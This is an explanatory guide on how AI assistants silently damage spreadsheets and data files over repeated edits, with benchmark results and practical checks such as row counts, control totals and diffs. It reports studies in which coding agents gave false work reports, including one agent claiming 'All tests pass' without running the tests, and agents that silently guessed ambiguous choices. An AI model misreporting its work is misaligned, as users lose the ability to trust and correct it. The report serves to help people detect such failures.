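DELEGATE-52 covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and genealogy. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and several pairs of edits. The model also received related documents that it did not need, such as Hack Club's policy on reimbursing expenses. Nineteen models went through ten round trips in each environment. Six of them show the range:

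| Model | Preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%. Results after a few edits were a poor guide to results after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

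On average, later round trips did less damage than the first. If each had done as much harm as the first, GPT-5.4 would have preserved only 56% of the content after ten (0.943^10) instead of 71.5%. This is probably partly because most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later rounds repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, but 66.9% when it went through different pairs. A new kind of edit therefore seems riskier than a repeated one.

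Results varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python programs almost without loss. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a field if it preserved at least 98% of a file after 20 edits. Python was the only field in which most models reached that level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models tended to do better on repetitive files with many numbers than on ordinary prose, but they did badly on companies' earnings statements, which are also full of numbers.

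### Larger files, longer jobs and tools

The researchers tested the effect of file size by having GPT-5.4 edit shorter and longer versions of files from five fields, including accounting and spreadsheets. With 1,000-token files, it preserved 97.3% of the content after two edits and 91.4% after 20. With 10,000-token files, it preserved 90.1% and 59.9%. The gap between small and large files grew from about 7 percentage points to more than 30.

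Even 10,000 tokens is only perhaps a few hundred rows of a table. The test therefore does not directly measure errors in a customer list of 20,000 rows, which an assistant would normally edit by writing a program.

Four GPT models also continued to 100 edits. All four kept getting worse, though most of the damage came early, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%. Removing the irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits from 71.5% to 77.8%. Users can get some of that benefit by giving the assistant only the files it needs.

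In the main test, the models wrote out the whole edited file themselves. The researchers then gave four GPT models a basic harness with tools for reading and writing files and running Python. All four did worse with the tools, by 6 points on average, even though a program can change one column without touching the rest. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

The models often did not use their tools to make precise changes. In about half of its edits, GPT-5.4 wrote out the new file itself rather than using a program to produce it. The test also left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Much everyday data work is of that kind, so the result is weak evidence against having an assistant clean a table with a program.

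### A few large failures cause most of the loss

In individual runs, a few round trips did a lot of damage while many did almost none, so the averages make the decline look more gradual than it was. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. They attribute about 80% of the total loss to these failures, and their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%.

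| Model | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with at least one by the tenth | Share of all drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Few files lose close to the average of 25%. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's files came through nearly intact, and a minority lost around half of their content. In the runs where it had critical failures, those failures lowered the score by a total of about 50 points, while smaller drops lowered it by only about 3 points per run. The drops add up to slightly more than the final loss because scores sometimes recovered later.

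A user who tries an assistant on one or two edits and finds no problem has learned little about how it will handle the next 18. GPT-5.4 completed the first round trip without a critical failure 86% of the time, but more than half of the runs had a critical failure by the end. A user who checked only the final file would find the damage, but would then have to work out which edit caused it and redo everything after that point.

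Large failures are easier to find by sampling than the gene-name errors, which affected about one name in 800. If a failure alters 10% of the rows in a table, a random sample of 30 rows has a 96% chance of including at least one altered row (1 − 0.9^30). The reader has to compare the sample with the original to spot any changes, but a reader who notices only 60% of altered rows still has an 84% chance of finding at least one.

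### Deleted and altered content

A model can damage a file by deleting content or by altering it. Laban and colleagues separated the two in 38 of the 52 fields by counting parts, such as the entries in a ledger. If 100 entries go in, 95 come out and the score is 80%, they attribute 5 points of the 20-point loss to deletion and the other 15 to alteration.

By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss with the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% with Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the damage from the stronger models was in entries that remained but were wrong, so a check that only detects missing entries, such as a row count, would miss it.

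The contrast was much weaker when the researchers labelled individual failures by type. Deletion then made up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that this method counts losing half a file as one failure, the same as getting one number wrong. In both analyses, alteration was the larger problem for the stronger models, but the size of the shift from deletion to alteration is uncertain.

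Counting parts can miss deletions when the model also adds entries. If a model drops five of 100 entries and invents five others, the total is still 100, and the method treats all of the damage as alteration. A user who relies on the row count would also miss the lost entries. Reading random rows of the returned file can't reveal them either, because they are no longer there to be picked. It is better to pick rows from the original and look for them in the returned file.

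### Objections to the test

The researchers responded to the discussion of their results in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work that people hand over with little checking between steps. They say their simple harness does not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with verification steps and tools made for specific file types. They give no figures for how much these measures help.

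The 25% figure comes from a test in which nobody looked at the files between edits and the model never saw the original again. A person who checked each version would probably have caught many of the critical failures before they spread. But many people use assistants without checking each step, and the test is a reasonable model of what can happen to their files.

A more basic problem is that a round trip can hide errors. Suppose the model puts a taxi fare in the food file when it splits the ledger. When it merges the files by date, the fare returns to its place and the score is perfect, even though the food file would have given the wrong total. A model can also do only part of an edit, which leaves less to reverse. A language model judged that 16.7% of 12,409 sampled steps were only partly carried out. The score therefore measures how well content survives editing rather than how well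 the model did each edit.

A model also loses points for well-meant changes, such as correcting a supplier's misspelt name or merging two payments that look like duplicates, just as it would for scrambling an amount. The researchers sorted failures into 11 types, including invented content, arithmetic errors and changes of structure, but had no separate type for deliberate corrections, so their results can't show how much of the loss came from attempts to help.

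Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had models revise essays that people had written in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. Their changes were larger than those of human revisers and tended to go in the same direction, whereas the humans' changes varied. If that also holds for repeated edits, the changes would add up instead of cancelling out. An assistant that tidies a column of customer comments could change their meaning in this way, and the damage would be hard to see because each new sentence reads well.

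Laban and colleagues describe the errors as silent, but they scored only the files and report no measure of whether the models mentioned any problems. Their results are good evidence of data corruption, but much weaker evidence of how often users would get no warning.

Real work is in some respects riskier than the DELEGATE-52 test, in which every instruction was complete and precise and nobody else was working on the files. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to change a paper's title. After the agent reads the file, a co-author rewrites a section. The agent then saves its older copy with the new title, which erases the co-author's work. The agent has done what the user asked, and no error message appears.

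### How quickly the models improved

Newer models have overtaken all 19 in the study. The scores within OpenAI's GPT family show how fast things were changing:

| Model | Version from | Preserved after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 14.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 71.5% |

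In 16 months, the loss fell from 85.3% to 28.5%, halving about every ten months. Extrapolating at the same pace, a GPT model from late 2026 would lose about 16%, though progress was uneven and GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4.1. The figures from early 2026 are probably too pessimistic for current models, but the trend gives no reason to assume that the problem has gone.

### Single edits to office files

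*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tests assistants on single requests. Its benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents, and each task specifies what must change and what must stay the same. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The assistant has to correct the total, the chart in the accompanying slides and the conclusions based on it, and leave the source records and all other states and months unchanged.

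The results date from September 2026 and cover the products WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, which ran a model labelled gpt-6-sol. A file passed only if it met every requirement.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: small changes to one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard: a spreadsheet, presentation and document together | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

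Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks. In all eight of its failures, a hidden sheet called "Lists" had become visible. This does little harm if the sheet holds only the options for a drop-down menu, but a hidden sheet can also contain salaries or notes that the user did not mean to share.

In the medium tasks, Codex made all the required changes in 49 files, but five of those files (10%) failed because something else had changed. WorkBuddy made all the required changes in 45 files, and eight (18%) failed for the same reason. A user who checked only the requested changes would have accepted all 13 files.

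Some edits were correct when made but would cause problems later. The person who ran the WorkBuddy tests reported that WorkBuddy replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The Dartmouth auditors often found the same hard-coding in spreadsheets made by people. In another task, WorkBuddy updated a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice meet the rules.

The zeros for the hard tasks are weaker evidence about unrequested changes, because no product made all the required changes in any of those tasks. The files also had to pass exact checks of wording and structure, which may have rejected some acceptable alternatives. Wu and Wu had not completed an independent human review of the results, and they warn against treating the scores as a fair comparison, because the products did not all work under the same conditions.

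To test the checking program on the easy tasks, the researchers made 50 files, each with the correct edit plus one unrelated change. The program rejected all 50 and accepted all 50 reference solutions. The unrequested changes it found are therefore likely to be real, though not necessarily harmful.

OfficeEditBench does not test repeated edits. Codex changed something outside the request in 10% of the medium tasks it completed. If each edit carried that risk and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such change in 20 edits would be 88%. The chance could be lower for similar edits, because they tend to cause the same error, and some errors, such as a hidden sheet becoming visible, can happen only once.

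## Limits and checks while the assistant works

A user can prevent many silent changes by setting limits before the assistant opens the file. Limits set in the harness are stronger than limits written in the prompt, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but can't overwrite a file without permission.

The steps below follow the order of the work. They use the earlier example of the customer file, in which the user wants only the dates reformatted.

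### Keep the original and declare the columns

Before anything else, the user should keep a read-only copy of the file exactly as it arrived and give the assistant another copy. This protects the only version known to match the source, which every later comparison depends on. It takes a few seconds, but it doesn't help if the file has already been changed. If someone opens a .csv file in Excel and saves it before copying it, the copy will contain the damaged postcodes. Marking the original read-only also gives little protection if the assistant can change file permissions, so the original is safer in a folder that the assistant can't reach. In a long series of edits, saving a copy after each one helps to locate the edit that caused any damage.

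The next step is to declare what each column contains and whether it may change:

| Column | Type | May it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number | Text | No |
| Postcode | Text, five digits | No |
| Sign-up date | Date, with the day first in the source | Yes, to year-month-day |
| Income | Number, where blank means "not stated" | No |
| Comments | Text | No |

The declared types prevent wrong guesses by type inference. For example, pandas keeps 02134 intact if the program tells it to read the column as text. The last column of the table rules out unrequested edits, such as filling in missing incomes. Writing these declarations takes a few minutes for a small file. For a file with 300 columns, it is quicker to declare everything fixed except the few columns that need to change.

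A declaration can be wrong. If one branch of the company wrote the month first, a strict program will stop at 04/13/2026, because there is no thirteenth month, but will silently misread 03/04/2026. The declaration also applies only to the program that uses it. If the user opens the finished .csv file in Excel, the default conversions apply again.

### Say which source wins

The file may conflict with another file or with facts the model learned in training. A sensible rule is for the assistant to keep the file's value and put any suggested correction in a separate column. This makes the model less likely to overwrite the file with facts it learned in training, but doesn't fully prevent it. In the film test by Yang and colleagues, three of the four commercial models still replaced some of the table's directors with the real ones when the prompt gave the table priority.

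The drawback is that real mistakes stay in the file until someone reads the suggestions. The rule also has to cover the conflicts that arise. For example, "The table has priority" doesn't help if the billing records and the mailing list give different addresses for the same customer.

### Say when to stop and ask

Assistants often make decisions that belong to the user without asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a company's "operating loss carryforward", a past loss it can deduct from later profits. The table lists separate figures for 2018 and 2019, but models often pick one reading of the question and answer it.

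In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents guess in this way. They took 51 prediction tasks and made it unclear which column the agent should predict. In a task about bicycle hire, they renamed the column "count" to "val_1", added a plausible alternative called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value". The five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. No more than 4% of any agent's final answers presented the choice as one the user could change.

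An agent choosing at random between two equally plausible columns would be wrong half the time. The result therefore shows that the agents guessed without saying so, but not how often real requests are this unclear. When each agent could ask one question before starting and a model answered truthfully, wrong choices fell to between 2% and 24%, though a real user might answer less clearly.

Getting an assistant to ask at the right time is harder. With a prompt that encouraged questions, agents also asked about tasks that were already clear. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions about these prediction tasks were about style. With a prompt that discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions in 94% of the unclear tasks and none of the clear ones. But in another 61 tasks, which didn't say how the result would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked with the same prompt, and Claude Haiku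 4.5 asked in only 5% of cases. No combination of model and prompt worked well on both sets of tasks.

The models may recognise more ambiguity than their behaviour suggests. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 trivia questions. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply asked to answer, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They sought clarification even less often when given relevant text, which is a bad sign for data work, where the user always supplies a file.

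Other evidence is mixed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites tests in which models asked too little, especially in long conversations, and made up missing inputs. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, stops to ask more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks. That figure doesn't show whether it asks about the right things.

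Models are better at judging ambiguity than at acting on it, so before work begins, a user can ask the assistant to list every decision the request leaves open. The list will probably include false alarms, because most of the models in the trivia test also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. For problems that appear later, a measurable condition is safer than the instruction "ask if anything is unclear". The harness can stop the work if an edit would change the row count or a source file won't open, even if the model hasn't detected a problem. Each stop takes some of the user's time, and a job left running overnight may be unfinished in the morning.

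### Edit with a saved script

The assistant should make its changes with a script that it saves, instead of writing out the whole file again. This prevents changes to cells that the task did not involve.

An assistant that can run programs may still write out the edited file itself. In the repeated-editing test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had such tools but wrote out the file itself in about half of its edits. The user therefore has to ask for a script and check that it produced the result, for example by running the saved script on the untouched original and comparing its output with the returned file. If the two differ, and the script doesn't use random numbers or call a language model, the assistant may have made further changes outside the script.

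Scripts work badly for free text such as customer comments, where no simple rule separates a spelling mistake from an unusual name. They also take some skill to read. A wrong rule can damage thousands of rows at once. A script can also hide individual edits. If it contains a list of 200 corrected company names, the model may have supplied them all from memory, so someone needs to check each one.

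### Keep a log of the operations

The last step is to log, for each operation, the number of rows before and after, the cells changed in each column, and the identifiers of any deleted rows. The log guards against a summary that lists work the code did not do.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by coding agents against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. When users challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The rate of false or unsupported claims may differ for data work.

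Even an accurate summary leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,115 programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

Any summary leaves some things out. A more worrying problem is that the further agents departed from their stated plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. A user who approved the plan may therefore see it repeated in the report and assume the agent followed it. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but according to the log it had only searched the test files for text and had never run the tests.

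The script has to compute its log from the results of its operations. If the assistant writes a script that prints the fixed text "12 duplicates removed", the message will appear however many rows the script deletes. A line that subtracts the new row count from the old one gives the true number. Producing such a log takes little work, but reading it takes time. The log also can't show whether an operation was the right one. It may accurately record that the script removed 300 rows, even if the user needed them.

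### Checking operations against the data

RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues describe in *Fail Loudly*, automates part of this work. They first audited DS-STAR, an existing agent that already checks and revises its own plans. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 data tasks. Of those 580 runs, 405 (70%) ended in silent errors, and in 84 the agent delivered nothing. An agent's own checks are therefore not enough to make its failures visible.

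In RADAR, the agent uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. It must name the inputs and settings for each operation. The software records these along with what it observes, including column names, row counts and the values in an inspected column. It then checks each new query against these records and rejects the query if it conflicts with them.

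Suppose the agent wants total sales for the United States and filters the country column for "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run normally and match no rows. RADAR rejects the query and returns the column's two values, so the agent can change the filter to "USA".

RADAR does this only if it has a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of different non-blank values in the column, and let the software list at most τ values. The list is complete if

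0 < d ≤ τ, and the list contains exactly d entries, all different.

Here d is 2, and the list contains two different entries, so "United States" can't be in the column. A preview of the first 20 rows wouldn't justify a rejection, because "United States" might appear in row 3,000. This condition avoids false alarms but limits what the check can catch. If the column contained both "USA" and "United States", the filter would pass the check but leave out every sale recorded under "USA".

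In the other example, the earlier request for two top-five rankings side by side, DS-STAR joined the tables without a rule for matching their rows and produced 5 × 5 = 25 rows. RADAR detects that both tables have several rows and that the query has no matching rule. Before running the query, it requires the agent to supply a rule or state that every combination is intended. The agent then matches the entries by rank, which gives five rows. Even with this check, the agent could still choose the wrong matching rule.

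Yan and colleagues ran both systems on the same 1,054 tasks with the same language model:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Delivered results with a wrong transformation, such as a bad join | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Delivered results with the wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Silent errors fell by 29%, but RADAR still made a silent error in more than a quarter of all tasks. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it would miss silent errors in runs that earned partial credit.

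The two systems also differ in how they find and read their sources, so the checks don't explain all of the improvement. RADAR made 377 silent errors without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, and 409 with them but without its careful reading of the sources. Both parts matter. An assistant that has seen only a file's name and column headings is poorly prepared to analyse it.

Even with the extra control, RADAR took an average of 89 seconds and cost about one cent per task on one set of 104 tasks, compared with 307 seconds and about three cents for DS-STAR.

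Wrong scope accounted for more than half of the silent errors that remained. If the user wants revenue from completed orders and the agent includes cancelled ones, every column name is valid and every value exists. The query conflicts only with what the user intended, so a written definition or a question at the start is more likely to help than another automatic check.

### Limiting an edit to one version of a file

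*RevGuard* describes a system that limits what an edit may change. Each edit has a contract that specifies which version of the file it applies to, which files it may change, how many lines it may change, and which passages it must keep. A contract for changing a paper's title might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and the section labels.

A language model drafts the contract from the user's instruction, another model reviews it, and ordinary software enforces it. The editing model can't loosen the contract after preparing a change, and the software saves only the exact change that passed a preview. If a co-author has edited the file in the meantime, the save fails, so the agent can't erase the co-author's work.

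Each of 144 test runs included a planted fault. None of the faults reached the saved files, and the agents completed the requested edit in 136 runs. A larger test used 30 tasks and three editing models. A later test tried Git, a widely used program for tracking and merging versions of files, on the same tasks.

| Method | Requested edit completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
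| Model changes selected passages, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git merges the changes | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract drafted by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by another model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git succeeded in all 36 runs where the only difficulty was that the file had changed in the meantime. But it checks whether two sets of changes fit together, not whether the user wanted them, and it saved many faults without reporting a conflict.

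These results come from small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting system that uses plain-text files. "No faults" refers only to the planted faults. In one run of the larger test, the system could not produce a valid contract, so the researchers call that test formally inconclusive. A contract also can't be used to check whether a permitted edit is right. In a follow-up test, a model changed a phrase in a hidden comment when it should have changed the heading. The software accepted the edit because it stayed within the two-line limit.

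The researchers did not test tables. A limit on changed lines would do little to protect the customer file, because reformatting the dates may change every row. Limits on columns, customer numbers and the row count would suit it better.

### How strict to be

Strict limits can block useful work. Under contracts written by people, 44 of 48 edits succeeded, compared with 46 under contracts drafted by a model. The difference is too small to mean much, but in one run under a human-written contract, the agent met a planted fault and cancelled the whole edit. RADAR also did slightly worse than DS-STAR on the 72 easy tasks in one benchmark, getting 80.6% right compared with 86.1%, a difference of four tasks. On the hard tasks, RADAR was right about twice as often as DS-STAR.

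Asking the user to approve everything is a poor alternative, because people may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans they see. Most individual actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. Still, the gap suggests people consider a plan more carefully than a long series of small requests.

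The assistant should therefore limit its questions to choices that would change the meaning of the result, and ask them together before starting work. Software can enforce fixed limits without involving the user, and the log can record reversible choices. For the customer file, the assistant might ask at the start whether every branch wrote dates with the day first, then interrupt the user only if the script would change a protected column or the number of rows.

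## Comparing the returned data with the original

Once the assistant returns the file, a computer can compare it with the untouched original. This comparison doesn't rely on the assistant's summary, and it finds changes made outside the saved script. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, because a file with missing rows has to go back whatever the later checks show.

The examples below use the same customer file of 20,000 rows, in which the user wanted only the dates reformatted:

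| Check | Original | Returned file | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column counts | 20,000 rows, 5 columns | 19,988 rows, 5 columns | Five customers missing and five others listed twice |
| Control total | Incomes add up to 752,000,000 | Incomes add up to 752,027,000 | Two customers' incomes trading places |
| Identifiers | Customer 00417 | Customer 417 | The right customer with someone else's postcode |
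| Types and permitted values | Postcode 02134 | Postcode 2134 | 02134 becoming 02139 |
| Missing values and distributions | 1,200 blank incomes | No blank incomes | A few altered names |
| Full diff | Customer 00417, postcode 02134 | Customer 00417, postcode 02139 | An error already in the original |
| Round trip | Income of 41,250 | 41,000, after conversion to thousands and back | A misreading that the reverse step repeats |

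### Row counts and England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, Public Health England (PHE), a government agency, collected positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories, published daily totals and passed the cases to contact tracers. Late on Friday 2 October, it discovered that 15,841 positive results from the previous eight days were missing from its figures, as the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* (2020). Everyone who tested positive had received their result, but the tracers didn't know about the missing cases, so they had not asked these people whom they might have infected.

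Accounts of the cause differ. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, blame Excel's old XLS format, which holds at most 65,536 rows, and write that everything beyond the limit was lost. Each test result took up several rows, so a file could hold only about 1,400 cases, according to an account quoted in Techdirt's *16K COVID-19 Cases Go Missing In UK* (2020). In a letter published by UK Parliament, Dido Harding, who ran the tracing service NHS Test and Trace, denied that the old format was the cause. She wrote that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold "and so were not uploaded".

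Which check works depends on which account is right. If software cuts a file off at its row limit, the file that arrives has exactly 65,536 rows, which is a warning sign because it is a round number in computing (2 to the power of 16). If a whole file fails to upload, the files that do arrive all match their originals, so only a count across all the files would reveal the gap. A user who asks an assistant to combine 12 monthly files should therefore compare the sum of the 12 row counts with the number of rows in the result.

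Irshad-Franklin, who directed the tracing operation at the time, states in *Witness Statement of Haroona Irshad-Franklin* (2025) that PHE's monitoring did not pick up the missing cases. Harding's letter mentions several other automated and manual checks, but none stopped the loss before it grew. Three quarters of the missing cases (11,968) should have appeared in the last three days. England reported an average of 4,853 new cases a day in the week before the discovery, then 10,436 and 21,140 on the next two days, when PHE added the backlog.

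Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* that tracing the affected cases took a median of six days from the test, compared with three days for other cases at the time. The government's scientific advisers had warned that the virus would spread significantly more if contacts took longer than 48 to 72 hours to isolate. Clark (2020), who chaired a parliamentary committee, quoted this warning when he asked Harding about the incident.

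Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas of England that happened to have many missing cases with areas that had few. They estimated that the failure was associated with more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths, but advised against taking these figures at face value. Findlater and colleagues followed the recorded contacts of the affected people and found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. However, 7.9% of the contacts met outside the home caught the virus, compared with 5.9% in the control group.

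The three-day delay is well documented, but the number of deaths it caused remains uncertain. Contact records leave out anyone the infected person did not name, and deaths were so rare that the second study could have missed a small increase. The comparison of areas includes unnamed contacts, but it may overstate the effect of the lost data because cases were already rising faster in some regions.

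### Control totals and identifiers

A control total can find one changed amount among 20,000, which a random spot check would almost certainly miss. In the example above, the total rose by 27,000 because an income of 36,500 had become 63,500. Bookkeepers know this pattern. Swapping two neighbouring digits a and b changes a number by a multiple of nine, because

(10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b).

A difference divisible by nine is a reason to look for swapped digits, although one in nine unrelated differences is also divisible by nine.

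Errors that cancel out leave the total unchanged. If two customers' incomes are swapped, branch subtotals will reveal the error only if the customers belong to different branches.

The check also works on a column that the assistant was supposed to change, if the user can predict the new total. Suppose the assistant converts 20,000 dollar amounts to euros at a rate of 0.90 and rounds each to the nearest cent. The new total should be 0.90 times the old one, apart from rounding. Rounding changes each amount by at most half a cent, so the total can be off by at most €100. Most of the rounding errors cancel out, so the total will usually be off by less than €1, and a difference of €60 needs an explanation.

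Comparing the customer numbers in the original and returned files produces two lists, one of numbers that disappeared and one of numbers that are new. If five customers are lost and five others are duplicated, the row count stays the same, but the first list shows the lost customers. Finding the duplicates also requires counting how often each number occurs. The lists often help identify the cause of a change. If 00417 has disappeared and 417 is new, the software has probably dropped the leading zeros, and the customer is still in the file.

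A badly damaged file can still have the right number of rows, the right totals and the right identifiers. If someone sorts only the income column, nearly every customer gets someone else's income. The file still has 20,000 rows and the same customer numbers, and the income column has the same total, average, highest value and number of blanks.

### Types, permitted values and the Xerox scanners

Rules for permitted values might require a postcode to have five digits, a sign-up date to fall between the company's founding and today, and a country code to come from an official list. The gene-name scanners used such a rule when they searched for dates in columns of gene symbols. Checking these rules requires only the returned file, so it can also find damage already in the original. Writing the rules takes longer than counting rows, because someone has to know what each column may contain.

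Checks for permitted values miss any wrong value that is also permitted. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did with a fault in Xerox office scanners. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan in July 2013 and found wrong room sizes in the copy. The wrong numbers were sharp and neatly printed. In a scanned table of costs, a 65 had become an 85.

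The scanners introduced these errors while compressing the image. They cut the page into small patches, grouped patches that looked alike, and stored only one patch from each group. If the software wrongly grouped a 6 with an 8, it could print a perfect 8 where the 6 had been. A safer version of the method also stores how each patch differs from the one kept for its group, but Xerox seems to have left out this step. Text recognition was switched off, so the errors came from replacing parts of the image rather than from misreading numbers as text.

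A rule that a room must measure between 1 and 200 square metres would have accepted all the wrong sizes. Kriesel noticed the problem because the copy showed about 22 square metres for one room and 14 for the much larger room next to it. The wrong cost stood out because such tables usually list costs in ascending order. Both errors broke a relationship between values, and rules can check some of these relationships, for example that the room sizes add up to the floor's total area, or that a delivery date does not come before the order date.

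Scanning the page again and comparing the results would not have been a reliable check. One model made the same errors every time, so its scans would have matched. Another made different errors in each of three runs, so a comparison would have revealed them.

Xerox first told customers that the problem did not occur with the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced it with the recommended compression setting and a higher resolution than Xerox required. On 12 August, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression setting. According to figures from resellers, hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use. Nobody knows how many documents these machines altered, and a user who kept only the scan has no original to compare it with.

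### Missing values, pandas and distributions

A script can also change data silently, even when no language model edits the values. By default, pandas reads empty cells in a .csv file as missing, along with NA, N/A, NULL, nan and several other strings. NA is also the official two-letter code for Namibia. If a file gives that code for 40 customers, pandas reads their country as missing, and the script writes 40 empty cells when it saves the file.

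Declaring the column as text protects the zero in 02134, but it does not stop pandas from reading Namibia's country code, NA, as a missing value. The user also has to turn off the default list of missing values with `keep_default_na=False`. Otherwise, pandas leaves out rows with a missing country when it adds up sales by country, so the results can omit Namibia without an error message. A control total would catch this, because the countries' sales would add up to less than total sales.

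The same defaults can hide changes during the comparison. A checking script that uses them reads both the original NA and the returned empty cell as missing, and may report that the two are equal. The script should therefore read every column of both files as plain text, with the default list switched off. Opening the files in Excel to compare them carries a similar risk.

Counting the blanks in each column before and after is quick and finds both invented values and lost ones. Comparing averages is a much weaker check. Suppose the assistant fills 1,200 blank incomes with the average of the other 18,800. The number of blanks falls from 1,200 to zero, but the average stays the same. The variance, a measure of how widely the values are spread, falls to 18,800/20,000, or 94%, of its old value. The standard deviation, its square root, falls by only about 3%, which is easy to overlook.

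For a column of categories, the user can compare how often each value occurs. If the original has 40 customers in Namibia and the returned file has none, the counts will show it. These comparisons often miss rare changes, because 30 altered names among 20,000 hardly affect any summary of the column.

The shape of the data can be suspicious even without an original to compare it with. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) points out that the UK's daily COVID-19 cases passed 6,500 on 24 September and then stayed close to 7,000 for a week. A second wave was under way, so a steady rise would have been more likely, and a hidden limit tends to produce a flat line. Cases could also have levelled off for other reasons, so such a pattern does not prove that records are missing, but it is a reason to compare the number sent with the number received.

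### A full diff

A full diff compares each cell in the original with the corresponding cell in the returned file, so it finds changes that summaries miss. The comparison has to match rows by a stable key, such as the customer number, rather than by position. If the assistant has sorted the file, a comparison by position shows a difference in nearly every row even if no value has changed.

The script should first check that the key is unique. If customer 00417 appears twice in both files, matching on the number produces four pairs instead of two, and at least two of them compare the wrong rows. If the file has no suitable key, the user can add a column with the numbers 1 to 20,000 before the work begins, tell the assistant to keep it, and remove it at the end.

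A full outer join of the original and returned data keeps the rows that the assistant deleted or invented and marks them as unmatched, whereas an inner join would leave them out.

For five columns and 20,000 rows, the script makes 100,000 comparisons in a moment. Writing the script takes longer, and reading the result can take longest. But columns that must not change should produce no differences to read. The request ruled out changes to the postcodes, so any difference there is an error, even if the new value looks sensible.

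A diff that compares only values can miss changes in a spreadsheet. If an assistant replaces a formula with its current result, the cell's value stays the same and the diff shows no change. The script should also compare the formulas and check whether any hidden sheets have become visible.

### Undoing the change

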